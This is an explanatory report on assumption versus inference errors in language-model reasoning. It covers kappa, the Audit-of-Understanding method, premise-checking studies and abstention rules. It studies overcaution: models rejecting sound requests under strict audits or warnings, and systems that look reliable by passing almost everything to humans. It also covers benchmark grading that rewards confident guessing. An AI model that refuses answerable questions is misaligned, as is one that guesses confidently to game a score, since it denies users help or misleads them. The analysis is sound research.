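A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Adjusting for chance matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two people each label 10 of 100 steps as containing an unsupported premise, but only 7 of those steps are the same. They agree on these 7 and on the 87 steps that neither marked, so their agreement is 94%, even though they agree on only 7 of the 13 steps that either of them marked. If they had each chosen 10 steps at random, they would agree on 82% on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.67.

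Kappa between the two members of Yu's laboratory was 0.653 for unsupported premises, 0.730 for invalid inferences, and 0.858 for reuse. They agreed on the location of the first error, or that there was none, in 41 of the 48 cases. Their agreement was substantial, but they disagreed enough to affect an estimate of the two terms. With so few cases, the gap between 0.653 and 0.730 may be due to chance.

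The conditions also favoured agreement, since both people could see the full written reasoning and the steps had already been divided up. Yu and colleagues point out that merging two steps or changing which steps count as connected can change the labels. Kappa measures only agreement, so two people who make the same mistakes get a high score. Colleagues from one laboratory may interpret "unsupported" in the same way, while people elsewhere interpret it differently.

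### How labelling mistakes change the two terms

Suppose a labeller checks the 1,000 answers in the example for H, catching 80% of the answers where it occurs and correctly clearing 90% of the others. Suppose also that these rates are the same for right and wrong answers. The table shows the result.

| True status | Answers | Labelled H | Labelled not H |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, wrong answer | 180 | 144 | 36 |
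| H, right answer | 120 | 96 | 24 |
| Not H, wrong answer | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| Not H, right answer | 630 | 63 | 567 |
| Total | 1,000 | 310 | 690 |

The labeller reports P(H) as 0.31, very close to the true value of 0.30. This is because the 60 missed cases of H almost cancel out the 70 false alarms. But the missed cases contain many wrong answers and the false alarms contain few, so the two terms change much more:

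Assumption error = (144 + 7) ÷ 1,000 = 0.151

Inference error = (36 + 63) ÷ 1,000 = 0.099

The true assumption error is 0.18 and the true inference error is 0.07. The total is still 0.25, but the assumption error now makes up 60% of it instead of the true 72%. The error rates also move closer together. Among the answers labelled H, 49% are wrong, compared with a true rate of 60%. Among the others, 14% are wrong, compared with a true rate of 10%.

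This labeller would have a kappa of 0.69 against the true labels, which is between the values for premises and inferences in Yu's study. The comparison is loose because Yu's values measure agreement between two people. Two labellers as accurate as the one in this example, whose mistakes were unrelated, would have a kappa of only 0.48 with each other. The people in Yu's study may have been more accurate, or they may have shared some mistakes.

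If we know how accurate the labeller is, we can correct the estimate. Let s be the share of H that the labeller catches and c the share of other answers that the labeller clears. If A is the true assumption error and R is the total risk, the reported assumption error is

s × A + (1 − c) × (R − A)

Solving for A gives

A = (reported assumption error − (1 − c) × R) ÷ (s + c − 1)

In the example, this is (0.151 − 0.1 × 0.25) ÷ 0.7 = 0.18, the true value. Researchers could estimate s and c by having experts carefully check a smaller sample.

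The correction works only if labelling mistakes are independent of whether the answer is right. A labeller who knows that an answer is wrong may search harder for an unsupported premise. Suppose the labeller catches 171 of the 180 wrong answers with H but only 69 of the 120 right ones, and that the 70 false alarms include 35 wrong answers instead of 7. The overall rates are still 80% and 90%, and the reported P(H) is still 0.31. But the reported assumption error is now (171 + 35) ÷ 1,000 = 0.206, and the inference error is 0.044. The assumption error is too high instead of too low, and applying the correction would raise it further to 0.259, which is more than the total risk of 0.25.

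Labellers can reduce this problem by working without seeing the grades, as the two in Yu's study did. But they will usually notice a wrong answer anyway if the problem is as easy as the one about the train.

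## Does checking assumptions before answering remove the first term?

By definition, a perfect check would reduce the assumption error to zero, but the total risk may not fall. When a question leaves out a fact, the loss can move from the assumption error to the inference error. Real checks also make mistakes. In tests from 2026, models missed many flawed premises when the prompt contained a mild warning, and rejected many sound questions when the warning was firm.

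### How the audit works

Audit-of-Understanding, the method that Abdaljalil and colleagues introduced together with the split, gives the model three prompts in turn. In version B of the train problem, where the question omits the speed, the steps might go like this:

1. The model lists the premises it needs, without solving the problem. Here they are that the trip is 180 miles long and that the train travels at 60 mph.
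2. It labels each premise "supported" or "missing" and gives a short reason. The length passes because the question states it. The speed fails because nothing in the question states or implies it.
3. It answers from the supported premises only. Without a speed, it replies that the time is 180 miles divided by the speed, or explains why it can't give an exact time.

In version A, the question gives 40 mph, so both premises pass the audit and the model can answer 4.5 hours. If the model multiplies instead of dividing, the audit will not prevent the wrong answer.

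The audit prompt tells the model to be "strict and conservative". A model that followed this closely might also reject "the train travels at a steady speed" in version A, because the question doesn't state it. The model would then withhold an answer that almost any user would want.

### Why a perfect audit makes P(H) zero

The paper's guarantees concern an ideal predictor, which chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss given the question Q and the accepted premises G⁺:

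â minimises E[L(a, A\*) | Q, G⁺] over all possible answers a

By Theorem 1, the dependence set (the premises the answer cannot do without) contains only accepted premises after a perfect audit. If two sets of premise values differ only on rejected premises, the predictor gives the same answer for both, because it uses only the question and the accepted premises. The accepted premises therefore form a support set, and some smallest support set lies within them. Every premise in the dependence set belongs to every smallest support set, so it must be accepted.

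If the audit is perfect, every accepted premise is supported. The dependence set then contains no unsupported premise, so H never occurs and P(H) = 0 (Corollary 1). The assumption error is therefore also zero.

The proof uses no facts about language models. It assumes that the predictor ignores rejected premises, then concludes that the predictor does not depend on them. A program that answered "7 hours" to every question would also have P(H) = 0, because its dependence set would be empty.

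Read literally, the paper's definition of H counts only premises that the audit rejects, so P(H) would be zero with any audit, even one that accepted every premise.

### Where the error goes

When the audit rejects a premise that the answer needs, the ideal predictor averages over the values the premise might have:

P(y | Q, G⁺) = Σ P(y | Q, G⁺, g) × P(g | Q, G⁺)

Here y is a possible correct answer, and the sum runs over the possible values g of the rejected premises. In the earlier example, 60% of the trains travel at 60 mph and 40% at 40 mph, so the predictor answers 3 hours if it has to name a time.

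The table compares it with two models that skip the audit.

| Model | Answer | Assumption error | Inference error | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses 60 mph 60% of the time and 40 mph otherwise | 3 or 4.5 hours | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Always assumes 60 mph | 3 hours | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Ideal predictor after a perfect audit | 3 hours | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The last two models give the same answer to every such question, so they are wrong equally often. The audit has removed all of the assumption error, but a user would see no difference. The first model does worse because it sometimes picks the less likely speed, which averaging would prevent even without an audit.

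The same is true of any question. A reasoner who fully understands the question already knows every premise it supports and learns nothing when the audit confirms one, so P(y | Q, G⁺) = P(y | Q). The ideal predictor therefore answers equally well with or without a perfect audit. An audit can help only a model that falls short of this ideal, such as one that invents a speed and then treats it as known.

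The third prompt allows a conditional answer such as "180 divided by the speed", which the formula does not allow. Such an answer can lower the total risk, but only if the grader gives it credit.

### An instruction instead of a restriction

Theorem 1 applies to a predictor that cannot use rejected premises, but the third prompt only tells the model not to use them. The prompt still includes the question and the whole list, with "the train travels at 60 mph" marked as missing, so the model can read that line and use the speed anyway.

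Gu and colleagues tested a similar instruction on two reasoning models, telling them to check that they had all the necessary information before they began. They also trained the models with a method called Judge-Then-Solve, in which a model first writes a verdict on whether it can answer the question. If the verdict is no, it must stop reasoning and decline. The table shows how often the models noticed that information was missing, how often they declined to answer, and how often they were right on complete questions.

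| Model | Method | Noticed the gap | Declined | Right on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| | Instruction | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| | Instruction | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

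The instruction helped a great deal, but the models still answered in 7% to 10% of the cases where they had noticed the gap. After Judge-Then-Solve training, they did so in less than 1% of those cases. Qwen noticed almost exactly as many gaps after training as it did with the instruction, so training improved only how often it held back an answer after noticing one. Both methods lowered accuracy on complete questions by about 3 to 5 percentage points.

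### The cost of an imperfect audit

A real audit can accept unsupported premises and reject supported ones. Theorem 3 gives an upper limit on how much these mistakes raise the total risk, compared with the ideal predictor after a perfect audit:

Increase in risk ≤ Σ β × P(unsupported) × P(used if accepted) + Σ P(needed) × α × Δ

Each sum runs over the premises on the list. The first covers false acceptances and the second covers false rejections. The table explains each factor and gives an example value.

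| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| β | Chance that the audit accepts the premise when it is unsupported | 0.1 |
| P(unsupported) | Chance that the premise is unsupported | 0.2 |
| P(used if accepted) | Chance that the answer depends on an unsupported premise that the audit has accepted | 0.5 |
| P(needed) | Chance that the ideal answer depends on the premise | 0.6 |
| α | Chance that the audit rejects the premise when it is supported | 0.1 |
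| Δ | The most that losing the premise can add to the loss | 0.5 |

With five premises like this, the two sums are

False acceptance: 5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05

False rejection: 5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15

If the ideal predictor had a risk of 0.10, the real one would therefore have a risk of at most 0.30. (The paper defines P(needed) over all questions. If 0.6 were the chance only when the premise is supported, the overall chance would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and false rejection would add at most 0.12.)

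The first sum has no factor for the size of the loss because every answer that depends on an unsupported premise gets the maximum loss, 1, even when it involves a lucky guess of 40 mph.

In this example, false rejections can do three times as much damage as false acceptances, even though the audit makes both mistakes at the same rate. A stricter audit could therefore backfire. If β fell to 0.05 but α rose to 0.2, the limit would rise from 0.20 to 0.025 + 0.30 = 0.325.

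The limit also grows with the number of premises. Each premise adds 0.04, so with more than 25 premises the limit exceeds 1 and is useless, because no loss is greater than 1. Abdaljalil and colleagues partly address this in a corollary that caps the loss from false acceptances at 1 per answer, however many unsupported premises the answer uses. If the five premises are independent, the cap lowers the first part only from 0.05 to 1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049.

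### A case where the limit is too low

Abdaljalil and colleagues concede that their limit may be loose because it can count the same damage twice when the audit rejects several premises together. The limit can also be too low if two premises state the same fact, although the researchers call it "always safe".

Imagine that the question gives the train's speed as 40 mph and also mentions that it takes a minute and a half to cover each mile. The model lists the length of the trip, the speed and the time per mile, all of which are supported. The audit always accepts the length, but it rejects each of the other two with probability 0.2, independently. Losing one of them does no harm because the model can work it out from the other. Losing both adds 0.5 to the expected loss. (Like the theorem, this example treats a rejected premise as truly lost, although a real model could still read it in the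 question.)

The audit rejects both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the risk rises by 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02.

According to the theorem, it cannot rise. The false acceptance part is zero because no premise is unsupported. In the false rejection part, a premise is needed only if it is in the ideal answer's dependence set. As before, the speed and the time per mile can each replace the other, so neither is in that set and P(needed) is zero for both. The length has α = 0, so it also contributes zero, and the whole limit is zero.

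The limit might be above zero if Definition 1 also covered impossible combinations, such as 40 mph with one minute per mile. There would then be only one smallest support set, as the earlier proof showed, and it might contain the speed. But this reading contradicts the paper, which explicitly allows several smallest support sets. Even on this reading, the limit would be zero if Δ measured the effect of losing the speed alone, since the time per mile would replace it.

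The damage could be greater in practice because mistakes about the same fact are unlikely to be independent. If the audit always rejected both premises or neither, it would lose the speed 20% of the time, and the risk would rise by 0.10.

One repair is to drop P(needed) and define Δ as the most that losing a premise could add to the loss, whatever else the audit has rejected. The increase in loss from false rejections is then at most the sum of P(supported) × α × Δ over all the premises. Here that sum is 2 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.20. The bound holds, but it is ten times the actual increase when the rejections are independent.

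The false acceptance part has the same flaw. If the model invents both a speed and a matching time per mile, and the audit accepts them, neither is in the dependence set. The theorem then includes no error from either, even if the invented speed makes the answer worse.

Exact duplicates may be rare, but the theorem does not assume that there are none.

### The paper's experiments

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the audit on three sets of school arithmetic problems (GSM8K, MultiArith and SVAMP) with three small models: Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Phi-3.5 Mini. They compared it with three other methods:

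- Ordinary step-by-step prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
- Self-consistency generates 20 solutions and takes the most common answer.
- CoT-decoding gives no instruction to reason step by step and instead looks for such reasoning among the model's alternative outputs.

With the audit, the accuracies for two of the models were as follows.

| Model | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP |
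|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 64% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 90% | 52% | 68% |

For Phi-3.5 Mini, the paper describes the gains as marginal.

The audit raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 4 to 8 points over ordinary step-by-step prompting. The abstract reports much larger gains, of up to 30% on GSM8K, up to 45% on MultiArith and 20–28% on SVAMP, but the 45% gain is relative to self-consistency.

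The self-consistency results are also surprisingly poor. If the 45% means percentage points, Mistral-7B got only about 19% of the MultiArith problems right with self-consistency, compared with 56–60% with ordinary prompting. Taking the most common of 20 answers should not normally do so much worse than answering once. The setup may have been faulty, in which case the largest gain is weak evidence about the audit's effect.

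Even the smaller gain depends on a low baseline. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reports that a Mistral 7B model got 56.2% on GSM8K with ordinary step-by-step prompting, higher than the 48% with the audit. The two papers may have used different versions of the model, and their prompts probably differed. In the 2024 paper, having models write a plan before solving the problem step by step lowered GSM8K accuracy for all four models tested, including from 56.2% to 45.0% for Mistral and from 94.2% to 92.0% for GPT-4o mini. A plan is not an audit, but these results show that adding a stage before the solution doesn't always help.

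The 90% for DeepSeek-7B on GSM8K is far above the 62.6% that DeepSeek reports for its 7B chat model in *DeepSeekMoE* (2024). An audit seems unlikely to account for a gap of 27 points, especially as the same model got only 52% on MultiArith, which is generally the easier test. One possible explanation is that Abdaljalil and colleagues mixed up two models, since they link to the older chat model but cite the report on DeepSeek-R1, a later and much stronger family of reasoning models. The other methods may also have scored close to 90%, since the paper says only that the audit matched or exceeded the best of them.

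These experiments measured only accuracy. Nobody labelled the answers for H, so there is no estimate of either term with or without the audit. A rise in accuracy can't establish the paper's claim that the method "substantially reduces hallucinations", because listing the facts in a question might help a model calculate, which would lower the inference error instead. A comparison with a model that lists its premises but skips the audit would help to separate the two effects.

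The problems were also a poor test of the assumption error, because most of them contain all the necessary facts. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found that 3 of 174 MultiArith problems, 27 of 300 from SVAMP and 26 of 300 from GSM8K were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed. These are minimum counts, since they inspected only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Even so, at least nine in ten problems in each set seem usable as written.

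Checking assumptions would not raise the score on the few questions that lack a necessary fact, even if the model noticed the omission. The answer key lists a number for these questions, and a reply that the fact is missing would not match it.

A model can still rely on an unsupported premise in a complete problem, for example by misreading a number. An audit might catch this, but these experiments can't show how often it did.

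### Model-First Reasoning

*Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (Kumar and Rana, December 2025) proposes a related method. The model first describes the problem by listing the things involved, the properties that can change, the actions available and the rules that any solution must obey. It then plans a solution using only this description. Kumar and Rana argue that many planning failures come from a poor description of the problem rather than poor inference, which resembles the distinction between assumption errors and inference errors.

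Kumar and Rana's method does not check the model's description against the question. If the model writes "speed: 60 mph" in its description of version B, the second stage treats it as given, even if the question doesn't support it. Kumar and Rana acknowledge that mistakes in the description carry over to the plan.

They compared the method with step-by-step prompting and with ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions such as using a tool. The tasks included scheduling medication, planning routes and solving logic puzzles. They rated unstated assumptions as "frequent" with step-by-step prompting, "occasional" with ReAct and "rare" with their own method. These are their own ratings of examples they selected, and they give no counts. The abstract mentions experiments that isolate the effect of separating the two stages, but the paper reports no results from them. The paper is therefore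 weak evidence that writing down the problem first reduces the assumption error.

### How well models judge premises

The audit's value depends on α and β, which Abdaljalil and colleagues did not measure. Three studies from 2026 measured similar quantities by testing models on both flawed and sound questions.

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,800 requests for information from databases with a flawed version of each. For example, a flawed request might refer to "the person with id 5" when the database does not settle what kind of person this means, and a model might silently assume that it means an actor. Sixteen models received both versions and had to write a database query or decline. One prompt had no warning, another included a warning that the question might contain errors, and a third included a statement that it did. That statement was false for the original requests,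 so it tested whether models would find a flaw just because they were told there was one.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes a smaller test of Llama-3.1-8B on 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones. Without a warning, the model never explicitly challenged a false premise. The researchers then told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, studied methods that extract a question's premises and check each one, much as the audit does. To test the checking step alone, they gave models lists of premises already known to be true or false. One set came from questions about cancer and another from facts in Wikidata, a public database.

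The table shows how often the models caught a flaw and how often they raised a false alarm. A checker that guessed at random would have a difference of zero between these two rates.

| Study | Model and conditions | Flaws caught | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Average of 16 models, told there may be errors | 67.2% | 17.4% | 49.8 points |
| Lin and colleagues | Average of 16 models, told there are errors | 93.1% | 67.9% | 25.2 points |
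| *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* | Llama-3.1-8B, told to point out false assumptions | 74% | 57% | 17 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, cancer premises, no extra evidence | 93.0% | 67.2% | 25.8 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, Wikidata premises, with web search | 93.7% | 23.7% | 70.0 points |

With the firmer warning in *PremiseSQL*, the models caught more flaws, but false alarms increased even more. The warning seems to have made the models more likely to object without making them better at distinguishing flawed questions from sound ones. With no warning, they caught only 31.9% of the flaws.

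Individual models differed widely from the averages. With the milder warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview caught 70.6% of the flaws and rejected only 1.0% of the original requests, while DeepSeek V3.2 caught 89.8% but rejected 56.3%. With the firmer warning, Qwen3.5-397B rejected almost every original request as invalid.

How often the models caught a flaw also depended on its type. With the milder warning, they caught 97.2% of requests with contradictory conditions, 61.1% of those missing a necessary condition (the type closest to version B), and only 24.2% of ambiguous requests. An audit may therefore catch most obvious contradictions but miss many of the silent assumptions it was designed to stop. Lin and colleagues also examined 8,000 failures and found that in 72.6% of them, the model had filled the gap with an unsupported interpretation or value.

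When the models wrongly called an original request invalid, they still wrote a database query about a third of the time. In those cases, the false alarm did less harm than you would expect from the table.

We can use these rates to get a rough idea of what an audit might cost. Lin's false alarms are for whole requests, while α applies to a single premise. If each sound request contains five premises, and the model calls it invalid whenever it rejects any of them, a false alarm rate of 17.4% corresponds to an α of about 0.0375. A rate of 67.9% corresponds to about 0.203. (This treats the rejections as independent.) The corresponding values of β are 0.328 and 0.069, the shares of flaws that the models missed. With the other values from the five-premise example, the limits are

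Milder warning: 0.164 + 0.056 = 0.22

Firmer warning: 0.035 + 0.305 = 0.34

The firmer warning nearly eliminates the cost of false acceptance, but the higher cost of false rejection more than cancels this out.

Wang's false alarms are a less direct measure of α because that study tested whether premises were true, not whether the question supported them. An audit for support should reject a true premise that appears nowhere in the evidence. But the results show what happens when a system corrects users whenever it can't confirm a premise. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and estimated that about 13% contained a false premise. They weighted each method's scores to match this mix. Answering the question without checking its premises scored best overall. However, the score for sound questions reflected only whether the model wrongly tried to correct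 the user, not whether its answer was right.

Evidence on small models like those in the audit experiments is also discouraging. Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This result comes from one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might avoid the problem.

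## Which term tells you where to intervene?

The larger term is not always the better target. Each term is only the most a developer could gain by eliminating the losses in that group of answers. The actual gain depends on how well the model does on the same questions after the change, and the developer has to weigh that gain against the cost of the change.

### The gain from stopping unsupported assumptions

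Suppose a developer stops a model from relying on unsupported premises. The model must still respond to the questions where it used to do so, and some of its new responses may be wrong too. Let q be the average loss on those questions after the change. They used to contribute E[L | H] × P(H) to the total risk, and they now contribute q × P(H). If everything else stays the same, the risk falls by

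Gain = P(H) × (E[L | H] − q)

At most, the gain equals the whole assumption error, which happens when q is zero. So the assumption error limits the gain but doesn't predict it. If the model does worse on these questions than before, the gain is negative.

In the 1,000-question example, the total risk is 0.25, and 60% of the 300 answers with an unsupported premise are wrong. The table shows what the developer might gain.

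| What the model does with the 300 questions | q | Gain | New total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers them all correctly | 0 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Does as well as on the other 700 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Declines them all, at a loss of 0.3 each | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Still gets 40% wrong | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Gives the same answers as before | 0.60 | 0 | 0.25 |

The second row could describe a model that gets every missing fact from a reliable source. In the fourth row, the questions are harder than the other 700 even without the bad assumptions. The last row resembles the earlier case of a perfect audit, where the model answered "3 hours" with or without the check.

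Eliminating the inference error on the other 700 questions would gain 0.07, more than the 0.06 in the fourth row, even though the assumption error is more than twice as large as the inference error. Stopping unsupported assumptions gains more only if the model then gets fewer than about 37% of the 300 questions wrong.

The 0.07 is also a ceiling. In the earlier breakdown, bad inference caused only 35 of the 70 wrong answers counted as inference error. But perfect inference would also correct the 30 answers in which the model guessed the right speed and then miscalculated, which the split counts as assumption error. The total gain would be 0.065, with nearly half of it coming from the assumption error.

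### Side effects and costs

A fix for one group of answers can make the other worse. Suppose the developer makes the model decline the 300 questions, and as a side effect it also declines a random 70 of the other 700. The model loses 0.3 on each of those 70 instead of an average of 0.1, so the gain falls from 0.09 to 0.076.

Training a model to reason better could also make it assume more, as may have happened with the Qwen3 models that Tong and colleagues trained on complete problems. Yu and colleagues looked for a similar trade-off between reasoning and factual accuracy in 58 sources. None of the sources established that a single change improved one and damaged the other under matched conditions. Yu and colleagues consider the question open because most of the comparisons changed several things at once.

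Costs can change which remedy is better. Suppose each wrong answer costs a company $1. A search tool that adds 5 cents to every question and prevents 60 errors per 1,000 questions saves $60 and costs $50, for a net saving of $10. A calculator that adds 1 cent to every question and prevents 35 errors per 1,000 saves $35 and costs $10, for a net saving of $25. The calculator is the better purchase, even though it targets the smaller term. If each wrong answer cost $10, the search tool would be better, with a net saving of $550 compared with $340.

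### When to abstain

Abstaining means declining to give a definite answer. If it has a fixed loss λ between 0 and 1, the best policy is to abstain whenever every available answer has an expected loss of at least λ:

Abstain if min E[L(a, A\*) | evidence] ≥ λ

The minimum is over the possible answers a. If wrong answers have a loss of 1 and right answers a loss of 0, this means abstaining when the most likely answer's probability is at most 1 − λ.

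Chow analysed this rule for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and Abdaljalil and colleagues adopt it for their audit. In the earlier example where 60% of trains travel at 60 mph, the best guess, 3 hours, has an expected loss of 0.4. A model should therefore abstain if λ is 0.3 but answer if λ is 0.5.

The rule needs accurate probabilities. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the usual approach of estimating the probabilities and inserting them into the formula. Suppose the model estimates that 80% of the trains travel at 60 mph. It calculates an expected loss of 0.2 and answers, although its real expected loss is 0.4 and the loss from abstaining is only 0.3.

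Good probabilities also help a model abstain selectively. Declining all 300 questions in the example gains 0.09, but the model had answered 120 of them correctly. If it could decline only the 180 it would get wrong, it would gain 0.126.

Chow's rule applies whatever the reason for the doubt. A model that is only 60% sure of a long multiplication should also abstain at λ = 0.3, even if the question supplied every fact. Abstention can therefore reduce either term. However, the split counts the penalty for abstaining as inference error, because a model that declines to answer is not relying on an unsupported premise. After the model declines all 300 questions, the assumption error is zero and the inference error has risen from 0.07 to 0.16. A developer who looked only at the new terms might wrongly conclude that the model had become worse at reasoning.

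Abdaljalil and colleagues point out that abstaining lowers the risk if λ is below the expected loss of a guess. But λ should reflect how much a missing answer harms the user. If a developer set λ to zero, a model that never answered would have no risk.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests in effect set λ to 1, because they score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. Kalai and colleagues (2025) proved that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer, because any guess with some chance of being right has an expected score above zero. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

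In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers slightly more questions correctly but makes almost three times as many errors.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Risk if λ = 1 | Risk if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.78 | 0.42 |

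GPT-5-thinking-mini has the lower risk unless declining is at least 96% as bad as a wrong answer.

As a remedy, they propose stating the scoring in the question. For example, a question could specify 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer. A model should then answer only if it is more than 75% sure, which is Chow's rule with λ = 0.25.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which updates their earlier paper and was published in *Nature*. They had four models answer each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then compared its two answers and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. The table shows the results when the question did not mention the scoring, with percentages calculated from the paper's rounded scores.

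| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Risk if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 0.28 → 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 0.46 → 0.27 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 0.48 → 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 0.40 → 0.34 |

The comparison greatly reduced the number of wrong answers, but it also lowered each model's share of right answers by 3 to 13 percentage points. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it for all four models.

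Telling the models how they would be scored did not make them cautious enough. Without the comparison step, all four scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence. The result suggests that a developer cannot put Chow's rule into practice just by telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be.

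Some newer tests penalise errors without stating a penalty in each question. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) scores models from −100 to 100, with zero for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, only three models scored above zero in the original results, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

### Training models to abstain

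The same incentive operates in training. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that rewarding only correct answers quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing, while a three-level reward that scored abstention between a right and a wrong answer preserved it. *KARL* (2026) found a similar effect on factual questions, where the simpler reward raised accuracy but eliminated abstention.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) went further and gave "I don't know" the same reward as a right answer. By Chow's rule, a model that maximized only this reward should answer only when certain. But the paper reports that Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of questions on one factual test and 27.5% on a science test, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The paper's explanation is that keeping confident right answers and declining the rest earns the reward with the least change to the model's behaviour.

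*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the size of the reward for abstaining and found that the size controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search for information, raises the reward when the model is unlikely to know the answer and lowers it if the model starts to refuse too often.

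Refusing too often is a risk. In a 50-question test, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combined an instruction to abstain with a check on the output. The models answered when they should have abstained in at most 4% of cases, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The instruction alone had already eliminated unjustified answers from these two models, so the check could not reduce them further.

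Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the share of questions that are incomplete. After Judge-Then-Solve training, one of Gu and colleagues' models declined incomplete questions about 70 percentage points more often, but its accuracy on complete ones fell by 5 points. Suppose λ is 0.3 and every definite answer to an incomplete question is wrong. If the 5-point drop came from wrong answers, the training lowers the total risk only when more than about 9% of questions are incomplete. If the drop came from declining, the threshold is about 3%.

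### Which check catches which fault

When a premise is missing, a system can look for it, ask the user or abstain. If the inference is bad, it can recalculate, check the steps, use a tool such as a calculator, or write a formal proof. Yu and colleagues match types of check to faults and list how each typically fails. The table applies their scheme to the train problem.

| Check | Fault it catches | Example | Typical failure |
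|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each premise with evidence | Unsupported premise | Nothing in the question gives a speed of 60 mph | The evidence has gaps, or the judge shares the model's bias |
| Apply a rule, recalculate or run code | Bad inference | 180 ÷ 40 is 4.5, not 7,200 | The check is incomplete, or it rejects a valid alternative method |
| Track which steps build on an error | Reuse of an error | The arrival time relies on the wrong trip time | The check misses a connection between steps |
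| Compare the answer with the written steps, or with the rules for answering | Contradictory or unjustified answer | The steps give 4.5 hours, but the model answers 5.4 | The check comes too late, or leads to needless refusals |

No single check catches every error. Checking the arithmetic with a calculator would miss the error in version B, and checking the speed against the question would miss the one in version A.

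A step checker that catches most errors can still create a lot of extra work through false alarms. Suppose it flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. In the example, 700 answers have no unsupported premise, and 70 of those are wrong. The checker would flag 63 of the 70 wrong answers and 63 of the 630 right ones, so half of its alarms would be false. Yu and colleagues cite a test of such checkers in which false alarms could outweigh a high detection rate.

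They suggest using a quick check to decide which answers need a more demanding one. The developer then has to evaluate the whole system, including how many questions it answers itself, because a very cautious system can look reliable by passing almost everything to a human.

### Whether different errors need different remedies

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the type of error predicts which remedy works. It defines a hallucination as a confident wrong answer and divides hallucinations by what happens when the researchers ask again without adding information. They reword the question, vary the instructions, and change how randomly the model chooses its words.

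If any of these changes produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", even though they know that Noah built the ark. If the model is confidently wrong every time, they call the error a confabulation. If it is never right but sometimes expresses doubt, they count this as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination.

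They applied 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations to two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which had to answer factual questions from memory. Seven of the methods use signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated answers. The table shows their average results when the models were not invited to admit uncertainty.

| | Semantic illusions | Confabulations |
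|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | 62% | 36% |
| Errors that the methods missed | 35.6% | 34.2% |
| Detected errors that they corrected | 29.5% | 3.9% |

Since the methods missed about a third of the errors, they corrected only about 19% of all semantic illusions and 3% of all confabulations. Methods that brought in outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20% of those they detected. No other group of methods clearly helped with confabulations.

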